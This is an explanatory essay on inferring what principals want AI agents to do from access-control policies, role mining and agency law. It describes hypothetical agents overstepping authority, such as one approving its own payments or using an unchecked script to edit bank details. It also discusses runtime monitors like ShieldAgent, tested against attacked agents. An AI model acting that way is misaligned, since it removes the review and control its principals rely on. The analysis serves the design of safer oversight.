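# Inferring what people want AI agents to do from access-control policies

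## What access-control policies record and what an AI agent needs to know

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may perform which operations on which resources. Nearly every organisation with shared computers uses it, which produces records: lists of who may open which files, definitions of job roles, rules about times and places, and logs of what people did. Most of these records are machine-readable because a machine has to enforce them.

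Access-control policies might also help show what an AI agent should do. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a payment system or an email account, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. To act well, it needs a specification, which is a statement of what it should do and must not do. Principals rarely write a full one, and often write only a sentence. Because an organisation's access-control policies already record in detail who may do what, the agent, or the engineer configuring it, could try to infer the principal's wishes from them. How well this works depends on what the policies contain and what the people who wrote them were trying to achieve.

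### The access matrix

The simplest permission record is a table. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) labelled its rows with "domains" (roughly, users or running programs) and its columns with the objects to be protected. Each cell holds a set of words such as "read" or "write". In Lampson's worked example, one domain owns a file, may read and write it, and has given two other domains permission to read it. Most cells in a real table are empty, so systems store the table in pieces. An access control list is stored with an object and lists who may use it, while a capability list is stored with a user or program and lists what it may use. A permission is an operation on a resource that the system will allow a given identity to perform. A grant is the decision or record that gives an identity a permission.

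In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to deny access by default and list only the conditions under which it is allowed. They reasoned that people will consider some objects inadequately in a large system, and that wrongly refusing access is then the safer mistake. An empty cell in an access matrix may therefore mean only that nobody considered the case carefully. They added that people quickly notice a wrong refusal but may not notice a wrong permission in normal use. If they are right, the errors that remain in an old matrix will mostly be ones that grant too much access.

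### Roles and attribute-based rules

Filling in a matrix cell by cell is laborious, and organisations tend to think in terms of jobs. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed assigning people to roles, which are named bundles of permissions that go with job functions. In their hospital example, a doctor can prescribe drugs, and a pharmacist can dispense but not prescribe them. When someone changes jobs, the administrator deletes the old membership and grants a new one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where both men worked, says this approach is appealing because roles stay relatively stable, while users and permissions are numerous and change fast. Somebody is therefore more likely to have thought about a role definition than about a single grant.

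Frank, Buhmann and Basin (2018), in *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models*, write the arrangement as a product of two tables of zeros and ones. Let z(i,k) be 1 when user i has role k, and u(k,d) be 1 when role k includes permission d. With K roles in all, user i holds permission d when at least one role supplies it:

x(i,d) = [z(i,1) AND u(1,d)] OR … OR [z(i,K) AND u(K,d)]

Actual matrices may fit this formula only approximately. A grant that the role structure does not explain is an exception.

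Attribute-based policies dispense with named bundles of permissions. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, give the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. The rule uses attributes of the user (nurse practitioner, cardiology) and of the resource (records of heart patients), and it could add circumstances such as the time or the user's location. A nurse practitioner who joins the department next month gets access without anyone editing the rule, which Hu and colleagues count as one of the main benefits. The reason for access is easier to infer from such a rule than from a bare tick, but the rule admits people its author never had in mind. Hu and colleagues also remark that authors typically write policy from the perspective of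 the object that needs protecting, so the cardiology rule covers who may view the records but contains very little about what a nurse should do in a day's work.

### Logs, audit rules and two principles

Logs record what happened, which permissions alone do not show. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's computing assets, made up of entries that each concern one event. Organisations use logs to investigate malicious activity, find operational faults and record users' actions. An access log can show that a clerk opened an invoice at 10:14, but it usually won't show why.

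An audit rule makes the system record an action, flag it or send it for review, without blocking it. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a related idea called "compromise recording", which they compared to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet: anyone can break in, but the damage will show. They thought it a weak substitute for prevention in computers, because a clever attacker can erase the traces. In modern offices, audit rules often cover conduct that the organisation wants neither to forbid nor to ignore, and an access matrix that marks actions only as allowed or not allowed can't represent this.

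Least privilege is one of two principles that guide the people who grant permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's version requires every program and every user to operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary to complete the job. NIST's *Least Privilege*, an entry in its catalogue of security controls, ties the principle to assigned organisational tasks and extends it to processes acting on behalf of users. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe the procedure as identifying the job, determining the minimum privileges it requires, and limiting the user to those. Inferring intent from permissions reverses this procedure, because it starts with the privileges and works back to the job. Where administrators have followed least privilege strictly, the privileges provide some evidence of the job, but they would show only an outline that fits many different days' work.

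Separation of duty requires that no one person perform two sensitive steps, such as initiating a payment and authorising it, which was already the standard example when Ferraiolo and Kuhn used it. According to NIST's *Separation of Duties*, the purpose is to limit the abuse of privileges that people legitimately hold, so that harm requires collusion. Ferraiolo and Kuhn distinguish a static form, under which nobody who can initiate payments may hold the authoriser role, from a dynamic form, under which one person may hold both roles but may not authorise a payment that he or she initiated. An administrator can verify the static form by looking at the role assignments, but verifying the dynamic form requires a system that tracks who did what to which payment.

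### An accounts office

A company's accounts office might have six employees and a payment system with four permissions: reading invoices (p1), creating payments (p2), approving payments (p3) and editing suppliers' bank details (p4). The matrix might look like this.

| | p1: read invoices | p2: create payments | p3: approve payments | p4: edit supplier bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | | |
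| Ben | yes | yes | | |
| Cai | yes | yes | yes | |
| Dee | yes | | yes | |
| Eli | yes | | yes | |
| Fay | yes | yes | | yes |

Ana and Ben are clerks, and Dee and Eli are approvers. Cai used to be an approver and is now a clerk, but everyone forgot to remove the old p3. Fay is a clerk who deliberately was given p4 to maintain the supplier records. None of this background is in the matrix. An AI agent runs under Cai's account with the instruction to "clear the invoice backlog". What may it conclude from the matrix?

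It is safe to conclude that the system will let this account read, create and approve, but not change bank details. It is also reasonable to guess that the two recurring patterns, p1 with p2 and p1 with p3, correspond to two jobs. Only Cai can both create and approve a payment, so the office may well want to keep those steps separate.

It is much harder to infer whether an extra permission was intended. Cai and Fay each hold a clerk's two permissions plus one more. Cai's extra permission is the result of neglect and Fay's is the result of a decision, but the table records both as "yes". Frank and colleagues state that exceptions are not necessarily errors, and that nobody can expect an algorithm to separate unintended exceptions from intended ones without additional information. Three of the six people hold p3 and only Fay holds p4, so a reader who distrusts rare grants would wrongly suspect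 Fay's. Looking at roles would lead to the same mistake if one person may hold two of them, because the clerk and approver roles together give exactly Cai's permissions, while Fay's p4 is the only grant in the office that neither role explains.

Someone who knows about separation of duty would look at Cai first, since creating and approving payments is the textbook example of a forbidden pair. But that is knowledge about accounting, which the matrix doesn't contain. Even a reader who has it can't tell from the matrix whether Cai's permissions break the rule, because the dynamic form of the rule allows Cai to hold both.

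### Able, permitted, asked

An agent is able to perform an action if its tools can carry it out, and permitted to perform it if a grant covers it. It has been asked to perform the action if the action falls within the task scope, the set of actions a principal has authorised for a particular task. Ordinary speech blurs these distinctions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make similar ones in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. They distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from what it is authorised to do. They also distinguish a permission, which concerns one specific operation, from a task grant, by which a user delegates part of their authority under stated conditions, and from an approval, by which a user or reviewer explicitly confirms a sensitive step.

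What an agent can do, what it may do and what it is asked to do are not always the same. Suppose the office still has an old import script that writes to the supplier database without checking permissions. An agent that finds the script could use it to change bank details without holding p4, but is not permitted to. Now suppose Ana asks an agent running under her account to get the backlog paid. Payment requires approval, which Ana cannot give because she does not hold p3, so her request goes beyond what the agent may do.

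Cai's agent is in a more awkward position. It can approve payments and the system permits it to, but the phrase "clear the invoice backlog" leaves unclear whether anyone has asked it to. If the agent guesses wrong, it will get no error message.

### What a permission check leaves open

A permission check determines whether a subject may perform an operation on an object under given conditions. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that the check starts from a request somebody has already framed, and that an agent frames its own requests. The user states a goal, and the agent chooses which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments, whether to recruit other agents and which ones, and when to consider the task done. A specification has to guide all of these choices, and the gaps are easy to find for Cai's agent.

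An agent must know which permitted action to take. Permission p2 covers payments against valid, duplicate and disputed invoices alike, and "clearing" a disputed invoice might mean writing to the supplier. The agent must know the purpose, since p1 lets it read invoices to pay them but also to compile a list of what every supplier charges. It must know how many payments to make and how much to pay in total, because p2 limits neither, and paying the entire backlog in one morning could empty the account. It must also know when to stop, whether at the end of the current pile, at the first sign that something is wrong, or never, if new invoices keep arriving.

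Offices have managed for decades with records that omit these things because employees and software supplied the rest. Employees know what a backlog is and whom to ask, and some of the purpose was built into the programs they ran. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe a bank teller who enters a deposit and an accounting supervisor who enters a correction. Both need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different programs and write different values to the transaction log. Ferraiolo and Kuhn therefore attached roles to whole transactions, which are programs already bound to particular data, rather than to raw read and write access. Wei and Xiong argue that access-control designers have assumed for sixty years that trusted code fixes the set of possible requests. That assumption fails for an agent, which decides on its sequence of requests as it goes along.

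Least privilege is also hard to apply, because the permissions a job needs aren't fixed until someone has picked a plan. Wei and Xiong imagine producing a report from approved records either by drafting it locally or by sending the records to a hosted analysis service. If an administrator trimmed the agent's permissions to exactly fit the hosted plan, the agent would still have too much authority, because the local plan doesn't require disclosing the records.

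One response is to write richer authorisations. Wei and Xiong object that permissions specify interfaces, although principals care about consequences. A permission to send mail, for example, doesn't specify which mail. Their proposed grant therefore specifies a task and a set of permitted effects, possibly with limits such as spending no more than $50. It also includes obligations that someone must meet first, such as completing a review, constraints on which sources may settle the details, and conditions on time, budget and further delegation. For the accounts office, this could mean payments against last quarter's undisputed invoices, up to a stated total, each with an approver's signature. That is far more informative than a "yes" under p2. Wei and Xiong have specified the model but not yet measured it in deployment. They prove that, provided the enforcement works as assumed, text the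 agent reads while working cannot widen the set of permitted effects. They also say that the proof does not determine which permitted actions the agent attempts, how often, in what order, or whether it finishes the task, so even a very detailed authorisation leaves the agent to choose among permitted actions.

The principal also cannot rely on the result to reveal that the agent acted improperly. Zhou and Zhang observe that completing a task successfully does not show that the agent stayed within its delegated authority. If Cai's agent creates and approves every payment itself, the backlog disappears and the suppliers are content, but the office has lost the second review of payments it thought it had.

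### Three views, and where they part

There are three broad views of how an agent should interpret records like these. The first is that permissions are the specification, so the agent may treat whatever its account allows as acceptable to the principal and whatever its account forbids as unwanted. The second is that permissions are noisy evidence, from which an agent or an analyst can infer what the principals want after allowing for mistakes and omissions. The third is that permissions only limit what the agent may do, and intent has to come from the task. Cai's agent would approve payments without further thought under the first view. Under the second, it would weigh the odd-looking p3 against the rest of the office. Under the third, it would find no approval in the instruction and leave the payments for Dee and Eli.

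Much of the disagreement depends on facts about organisations, starting with how many existing grants anyone intended. Hu and colleagues warn that users accumulate privileges over time when owners fail to revoke access, as happened with Cai. A permission like Cai's p3 is an over-grant, meaning one the principals would not endorse if they considered it. Treating permissions as instructions is a tolerable shortcut if over-grants are rare, but reckless if they are common. Common over-grants also make it harder to infer what people want from the records.

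The views also differ on how to interpret what the matrix leaves out. The blank under p4 in Cai's row could reflect a decision to keep clerks away from bank details, or only the default. Some actions have no column at all, such as writing to a supplier about a disputed invoice, which the payment system's designers had no reason to include.

Access grants can also contradict written rules. A rule may forbid the same person from both creating and approving payments while the grants allow Cai to do both, and someone has to decide which record better reflects what the office wants. The conflict may not be visible in any single system, since NIST notes that violations of separation of duty can span several.

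Finally, the records concern people. Lampson observed in 1971 that the reasons for protecting users from one another are just as strong when "user" is replaced with "program", and a permission can readily limit what an agent does. It is less reliable as evidence of what anyone wants an agent to do. Hu and colleagues allow the requester to be software but note that it is usually assumed to be human. Whoever first gave Cai p3 was judging whether Cai, then an approver, could be trusted to look at payments one at a time, not whether an AI system should approve several hundred of them in an afternoon.

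## The view that existing permissions can serve as the agent's instructions

An agent running under Cai's account could avoid guessing by treating the account's permissions as its instructions. This rule is better understood as a design practice than as a position, since no author seems to defend it in its pure form. Engineers give an agent the permissions of the person it works for, that person writes a short prompt, and the agent relies on the permissions for whatever the prompt leaves out.

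### Why an organisation might rely on its permissions

Permissions have advantages over prompts because they are explicit and the system enforces them. An instruction in a prompt not to change bank details works only if the agent follows it. Ana lacks p4, so the system blocks the change even if her agent has badly misunderstood her.

Permissions also cover matters that nobody would think to put in a prompt. When Ana asks for help with invoices, she won't think to mention that suppliers' bank details are off limits or that someone else has to approve the payments. The office made those decisions long ago and her agent inherits them, so she needn't remember them.

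An organisation can also reconstruct which rules applied at a given time. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that labels each decision with a hash, a short fingerprint of the policies then in force. An auditor can later run the old request against the old policies and get the same decision. Before changing a policy, an administrator can run stored cases through the new version to see which actions it would newly allow, refuse or send to a person. Engineers can also keep old prompts, but a language model may act differently when given the same prompt again.

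Access records can also show who acted. When an agent works on a user's behalf in Microsoft's identity system, it presents a token (a digital credential) that identifies both the user and the agent, with the agent listed as the acting party. A log built from these tokens could distinguish the payments Ana created from those her agent created.

People also check permissions, at least in principle, whereas a second person rarely reads an employee's one-line prompt. Microsoft advises administrators preparing for its Copilot assistant to find document sites with fewer than two owners, because owners are needed to review and correct access.

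Finally, role definitions describe jobs. Entra Diff's *Ai Administrator* (2026), a dated record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists what Microsoft's AI Administrator role covers, including approving and publishing a company's own Copilot agents, viewing usage reports, and creating support tickets. An agent working for someone in this role would start with a rough job description that nobody had to write for it.

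### Assistants that inherit their user's permissions

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, inherits its user's permissions. Microsoft uses the organisation's existing role-based controls to limit Copilot to data that the signed-in user may already access. When an employee asks for a project summary, Copilot bases it on files that the employee could already open.

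Using existing permissions as the assistant's instructions saves the organisation from writing a separate policy, but it makes those permissions matter more. In its 2024 documentation, Microsoft told customers it was important to use the available permission models to give the right people access to the right content. A salary file left open to the whole company might go unnoticed for years until an assistant finds it for anyone who asks.

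Copilot Cowork is a closer test because it not only reads but also sends emails, schedules meetings and manages files. Microsoft states in the product's *Application card* that Cowork stays within the user's existing permissions. But Cowork takes its tasks from what the user tells it, not from those permissions, and it asks for the user's approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or modifying a file. The user already has permission to send the email, so asking would be pointless if permission were enough. Users can turn off the prompt for similar actions, but only for the current conversation. Cowork also can't delete files or folders in Microsoft's cloud storage, although its users ordinarily can.

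Microsoft applies a similar restriction to agents that have their own identities. A user can consent to such an agent reading their mailbox, but Microsoft blocks broad administrative privileges across an organisation. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, argues more generally that user access and agent access are not interchangeable. In one example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send the payment instruction until the approval threshold is met.

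In these designs, permissions mostly prohibit actions. The agent learns what it should do from the user's request, and the user's approval acts as a check on how the agent has interpreted that request.

### From policy documents to runtime checks

Much of what an organisation wants is written in handbooks and regulations, which no permission system enforces. If engineers could turn those documents into rules that a machine can check, an agent's inherited rules would cover far more than access to files. Chen, Kang and Li (2025) attempt this in *ShieldAgent*, which presents an AI agent of the same name that checks another agent's actions against rules extracted from documents such as the EU AI Act and the handbook of the software company GitLab.

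To convert a document, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, first splits it into separate policies. For each policy, it records the constraint, the definitions of terms, the conditions under which the policy applies, and the source. It then translates each policy into a logical rule made of statements that are true or false at each step of the agent's work. Some statements describe the situation, such as "the data is confidential", and others describe an action, such as "delete the data". The logic includes operators such as "always" and "until", so a rule can also govern the order of events.

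The first rules are usually too vague to check, so GPT-4o rewrites them in terms of things a program can observe, splits compound rules into simple ones, and merges duplicates. It repeats this until nothing changes or a budget runs out, and human experts may then correct the result. The system groups the finished rules by action, so an attempt to delete data brings up only the rules relevant to deletion.

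At runtime, ShieldAgent identifies the action the other agent is about to take, retrieves the relevant rules, and works out which statements are true by searching the agent's history and running checks. Each rule r also has a weight θ(r), which the system learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe. ShieldAgent then compares two situations that differ only in whether the agent takes the action, and gives each a probability:

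P(situation) = (1/Z) × exp(sum of θ(r) over all rules r that the situation satisfies)

Z is a constant that scales the probabilities. ShieldAgent allows the action if P(action taken) − P(action not taken) is at least ε, a threshold that users can adjust.

Suppose the only relevant rule forbids deleting confidential data without authorisation, and its weight is 2. An unauthorised deletion breaks the rule, while leaving the data alone satisfies it. If Z makes the two probabilities add up to one, they are about 0.12 for deleting the data and 0.88 for leaving it alone. The difference is −0.76, so with ε at zero ShieldAgent blocks the deletion.

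Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on 3,110 records of agents working in six web environments, half of them safe and half containing violations the researchers had induced by attacking the agent. It classified 90.4% of the records correctly when the attack targeted the agent's memory or knowledge base, and 91.7% when it targeted the web pages the agent was using. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe records and identified 90.1% of the violated rules. Breaking the policy into separate checks evidently helps, since GPT-4o, when given the whole policy and asked for a verdict, was right about three-quarters of the time but identified only 31.5% of the violated rules.

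The results were weaker when ShieldAgent supervised an agent while it worked. The share of completed GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. That is a large improvement, but the agent still broke a rule in about half of the tasks it completed.

Some errors arise before any checking begins, because a translated rule may differ from the original. Zhou and Zhang note that the correctness of systems of this kind depends on whether the translation preserves the intended restriction. In one example from Chen and colleagues, GitLab's policy forbids people to access, modify, delete or disseminate confidential information without authorisation, but the extracted rule only forbids deleting it. The method deliberately splits compound policies, so other rules may cover the remaining three verbs, but someone would have to check that the rules together cover all four.

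The example is also unclear about whose authorisation counts. The policy is about people who lack authority over the data. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues explain almost the same rule as a ban on deleting data without the user's consent. An employee can consent to the deletion of a file they have no authority to delete, so the two readings would permit different deletions.

The weights also change the meaning because they let one rule outweigh another. Chen and colleagues introduced them because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute would block too many safe actions. Suppose a second rule, with a weight of 3, requires the agent to delete data when a customer asks. Deleting the data now satisfies the heavier rule, so the difference becomes about +0.46 and ShieldAgent allows a deletion that people "must not" carry out under the handbook.

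A rule also can't depend on anything the system can't observe. If the accounts office wants its agent to leave disputed invoices alone, but people record disputes only in email, a checker connected only to the payment system can't identify the disputed invoices. Newer models would probably make fewer translation mistakes than GPT-4o, released in 2024, but they would still need access to the missing information.

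The benchmark can't detect all of these problems. Chen and colleagues created the unsafe examples by making agents violate policies that GPT-4o had already extracted, so a requirement that GPT-4o missed when it first split up the handbook would not affect the scores.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues avoid automatic translation by encoding only policy decisions that the organisation has already made. Their checkpoint refuses an action if any matching rule forbids it, and sends the action to a person if no rule matches or required evidence is missing. On 60,000 synthetic cases it gave the expected answer 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped. The researchers then tried 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. Two people judged these cases independently and agreed on all of them. Rule-based systems were more cautious than those two people, so explicit rules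 that are safe and consistent can still give answers that people would not give. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the two people's decisions.

### Actual authority in agency law

Courts have long had to decide what one person may do on another's behalf when the instructions are incomplete. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) comes from an influential summary of US law on this question. Its central idea is actual authority. A human agent has actual authority to take an action if, at the time, they reasonably believe that the principal wishes it, in accordance with the principal's "manifestations" to them. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so it applies to AI systems only by analogy.

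Whether permissions can serve as instructions depends partly on whether a grant is a manifestation. According to Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a principal's actions can count as well as words, provided that the agent's belief about what the principal wants is reasonable and based on them. Fay's p4 seems to qualify. The office gave Fay that permission to have the supplier records maintained, and Fay could reasonably conclude that the office wants the bank details updated when a supplier changes banks.

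Cai's p3 is different. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Cai has changed jobs and should realise that the office no longer wants Cai to approve payments, even though the system still allows it. An AI agent using Cai's account may know nothing about the job change. Oddly, it might then claim more authority the less it knows about the office. A court could avoid this result by finding it unreasonable to rely on an old permission without asking.

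The test also concerns what the principal has communicated to the agent in question. The office gave p3 to Cai, probably before anyone there had thought about AI agents. If Cai's manager later reviews what the account can do and then connects an agent to it, that new decision is much better evidence of what the manager wants the agent to do. If the software copied Cai's permissions by default, it is hard to identify anyone who expressed a wish about the agent.

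A request can authorise more than it mentions. Open Casebook quotes section 2.02, under which authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Its example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes raises the questions of whether the owner would need to separately authorise turning a particular socket counterclockwise, and whether the owner would have authorised opening a laboratory to develop new brakes. The sensible answer to both is no. Giving the mechanic a key to the whole workshop would change neither answer, because the request determines the scope of the job.

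For Cai's agent, "clear the invoice backlog" might well cover creating payments, because the job requires it. It might even cover approving them, if the agent had good reason to think the office wanted one person to do both. Holding p3 makes that belief somewhat more reasonable, but doesn't prove it correct. Section 8.09 also requires agents to act only within their actual authority, which would make little sense if being able to do something were enough to authorise it.

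### *Van Buren* and the open gate

A different area of US law gives permissions much more weight. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether a person with valid access commits this crime by using that access for a forbidden purpose.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, accepted $5,000 from a friend to use a law enforcement database to find out whether someone was an undercover officer (IPWatchdog, 2021). He ran a licence-plate search with his own valid access. The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes that department policy prohibited officers from using the database for personal purposes. A federal jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

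The Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three. Under its reading, according to Proskauer (2021), a person exceeds authorised access if they are allowed to use a computer but obtain information from areas of it that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so his motive didn't matter. Project DisCo's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* notes that Justice Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalise ordinary employees, and Schneier on Security's *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021) lists some of the examples, including checking sports scores or updating a dating profile on a work computer. In dissent, Justice Thomas replied that Van Buren had used his access in circumstances that were "expressly forbidden",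 according to Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion*.

The Court was interpreting a criminal statute, so its decision is weaker support for treating permissions as final than it looks. The decision determines when misusing access becomes this particular federal crime, but it does not make the misuse acceptable to an employer. Van Buren's department forbade personal searches before and after the ruling, even though the database let him make them. Likewise, a court could find that Cai's agent had not exceeded its access by approving payments, and the office could still rightly complain that nobody had asked the agent to approve them.

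In a footnote, the Court also declined to decide whether only technical limits can close a gate or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. The digital-rights group EFF points out that the Court refused to treat a ban on using a database for non-police purposes as a criminally enforceable limit on access. EFF infers that companies can't easily turn their terms of use into such limits by clever drafting. Even so, if Cai's office has a policy against clerks approving payments but never removed p3, so the software still allows it, *Van Buren* doesn't settle whether the gate is up or down.

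### Allowing and asking

The main objection to using permissions as instructions is that being permitted to do something is different from being asked to do it. An agent that knew only its permissions would have a long list of possible actions and no reason to take any of them.

A defender of the practice can reply that a role description does include duties. If Dee holds the approver role and never approves anything, Dee is failing at the job. Dee's agent could therefore reasonably treat a waiting payment as something to deal with, while Ana's agent should leave it alone. The AI Administrator list that Entra Diff records can be read the same way, since approving and publishing a company's agents is presumably somebody's job.

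Roles do help to show whose work something is, as the reply says. But the same list includes viewing usage reports and creating support tickets, and no employer wants an administrator to create tickets when nothing is wrong. Duties and mere powers appear in the list in the same form, so a reader must already know the job to tell them apart and to know when a duty applies.

Software can attach obligations to a permission. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose a system that evaluates a request under a set of policies and returns a decision and a set of obligations, such as obtaining human approval, notifying someone or writing an audit record. Such a rule could require Cai's agent to get Dee's signature before a payment goes through. But the obligation arises only after the agent requests the payment, so the agent still has to learn from some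 other source which payments to request.

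## The view that intent can be recovered by policy mining

Policy mining tries to recover the intent behind existing permissions. Ana and Ben, for example, hold the same two permissions because somebody thought clerks needed them, though the accounts office may never have written that down. A mining algorithm takes existing grants, or logs of what people did, and looks for the roles or rules that probably produced them. Organisations mainly want this when they are replacing an old access system and don't want to write every new rule by hand.

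Policy mining is attractive for AI agents because a mined policy might be closer to what the principals want than the raw permissions are. An office usually treats people in the same job alike, so its intentions recur throughout the matrix, while a mistake usually affects one person. An algorithm that picks out the recurring patterns should therefore recover the intentions and leave out most of the mistakes. Cai's agent could then follow the recovered policy for clerks and ignore any permission that didn't fit it.

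### Compression and inference

Role mining is the oldest form of policy mining. It takes a table of users and permissions and produces a set of roles and a list of who holds each one. Most early algorithms treated this as data compression. Some looked for the fewest roles that would reproduce the table within a set number of errors, and others fixed the number of roles and minimised the errors.

Frank and colleagues argue that compressing the table into a short list of roles solves the wrong problem, although a short list is convenient for administrators. The resulting roles are often artificial bundles that nobody can match to a job. An algorithm that has to fit the table closely will also reproduce mistaken grants in the new system. Someone must also choose the number of roles or tolerable errors in advance, and organisations rarely know what those numbers should be.

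They propose asking which roles most likely produced the table. The number of roles and exceptions must then be estimated. If a table has little structure, a good algorithm should find few roles and not add more just to improve the fit.

This approach assumes that an underlying set of roles approximately produced the table, that those roles reflect the organisation's security policies and business processes, and that the table also contains an unknown number of exceptions. Inferring intent from the roles depends on the second assumption, which can't be confirmed from the table alone. For example, if a software supplier had shipped the payment system with ready-made user groups and the office had never changed them, role mining would recover the supplier's idea of an accounts office.

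### Adding probability and noise

To turn the Boolean (yes-or-no) formula for roles into a statistical model, Frank and colleagues let β(k,d) be the probability that role k does not contain permission d. A user lacks a permission only if all of that user's roles lack it, so:

P(user i lacks d) = product of β(k,d) over all roles k that user i holds

Each extra role can only lower this probability. The model also needs a way to produce exceptions. With probability ε, a cell has nothing to do with roles, and a coin that lands on "yes" with probability r determines it. Putting the two parts together gives:

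P(user i holds d) = ε × r + (1 − ε) × [1 − product of β(k,d) over user i's roles]

The algorithm searches for the role assignments and the values of β, ε and r that make the whole table most probable. It alternates between estimating which roles each user holds, given the current contents of the roles, and revising those contents given the estimated assignments. The fitted model gives a probability for every cell, so it can also rank the grants that look out of place. A person can check those first, which is far less work than reviewing every cell.

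### Decomposing the accounts office

The accounts office has 24 cells, 14 of which are grants. Suppose a miner finds a clerk role with p1 and p2, and an approver role with p1 and p3.

| | Roles assigned | Grants explained | Grants left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clerk | p1, p2 | none |
| Ben | clerk | p1, p2 | none |
| Cai | clerk and approver | p1, p2, p3 | none |
| Dee | approver | p1, p3 | none |
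| Eli | approver | p1, p3 | none |
| Fay | clerk | p1, p2 | p4 |

The two roles reproduce 13 of the 14 grants and all ten blanks, and no other pair of roles could do better. A perfect fit requires a third role, which could contain p4 alone or p4 with p1, p2 or both. These four versions fit equally well. The matrix can't show whether Fay has a small extra duty or a different job.

By any statistical standard this is an excellent result, but Cai's forgotten p3 fits perfectly and Fay's deliberate p4 is the only exception.

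The noise model doesn't help. Frank and colleagues start their fitting from ε = 0.1 and r = 0.5. With those values, and assuming the contents of the two roles are certain, the probability of seeing p3 in Cai's row is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if Cai is only a clerk and 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95 if Cai is also an approver. The other three cells are equally probable either way, so Cai's row is 19 times as probable if Cai has both roles. Fay's p4, which neither role contains, has a probability of only 0.05.

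Mining alone can't separate errors from intended exceptions, so Frank and colleagues would send the exceptions to someone who knows the organisation. That person would ask Fay about p4 but never hear about Cai's p3, which is a mistake but isn't an exception because it fits a role. When people change jobs and keep their old access, they keep a bundle of permissions that somebody once put together for good reasons, and a role miner will identify that bundle as a role.

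A model that allowed each person only one of these two roles would flag Cai's p3, but it would flag Fay's p4 as well.

Personnel records can add some of the missing information. Frank and colleagues also tested a version of their algorithm that favours giving similar roles to people with the same business attribute. In data from a large company with 4,900 users, knowing someone's organisational unit removed an average of 87.8% of the uncertainty about a permission, while knowing their job code removed only 49.7%. The researchers had expected the job code to be highly informative, but it recorded the type of contract. In the accounts office, p3 and p4 would look equally odd if the personnel file listed both Cai and Fay as clerks. Only a note explaining why Fay has p4 would distinguish them.

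### Predicting the permissions of new users

Nobody knows the true roles in a real organisation, so Frank and colleagues tested role-mining algorithms indirectly. They hid a random 20% of users and mined roles from the rest. They then gave each hidden user the roles of the most similar visible user and counted the user-permission entries this got wrong. An algorithm that has fitted one-off exceptions should do worse on this test, because those exceptions, unlike real structure, should not recur among the hidden users.

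They compared several algorithms on the large company's data and on six public datasets from HP's research laboratories. On one firewall policy with 325 users and 590 permissions, their model that lets people hold several roles got 3.4% of cells wrong, while a greedy algorithm that builds roles one at a time to match the table got 19.5% wrong. On another firewall policy, the figures were 4.6% and 13.6%. The gap nearly vanished for an HP customer with 10,021 users, at 2.4% and 2.5%. On a dataset with 35 users, the greedy algorithm had the lower median error, but the results varied too much to show which was better. Probabilistic mining was therefore more dependable across datasets, though it wasn't the most accurate on every one. The error rates are less impressive than they look because most cells in a real table are empty and easy to predict.

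Good prediction on the HP customer's data is also weak evidence about the roles themselves. The model with several roles per person used 187 roles. Another model, which puts each person in a single group, needed fewer than five groups on average and did slightly better, predicting 1.9% of cells wrongly. An analyst could present either the roles or the groups to the customer's managers as the policy they had intended.

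In a separate experiment, Frank and colleagues built tables from known roles and randomised between 5% and 75% of the cells. Compared with the clean tables, the reconstructions had at most about 8% false negatives and 7.5% false positives. The cells the models were most confident about were also the least likely to be wrong. These are strong results, but the errors were random, as the noise model assumes. If the office used a faulty template that gave p4 to every new clerk, the algorithm would learn that clerks edit bank details, and predicting this mistake would improve its score on the test with hidden users.

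### Mining rules from attributes

Attribute-based mining looks for rules that describe people and resources instead of bundles of permissions. In *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (2013), Xu and Stoller presented what they believe is the first such algorithm. It takes a list of grants and data about users and resources, such as departments and document types. One can always write a rule for each grant that names the person and the resource, but this only restates the list. Xu and Stoller therefore avoid naming individual people or resources wherever possible and prefer policies with fewer elements.

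The algorithm picks a grant that no rule covers yet and writes a narrow rule that covers it. It then tries to generalise the rule by replacing particular values with relationships. For instance, if a computer science lecturer can open a computer science gradebook, the new rule might require only that the two departments match. The algorithm keeps a generalisation only if it gives no current user a permission that they lack. Once rules cover all the grants, it merges and simplifies them, then selects those with the highest ratio of newly covered grants to rule size.

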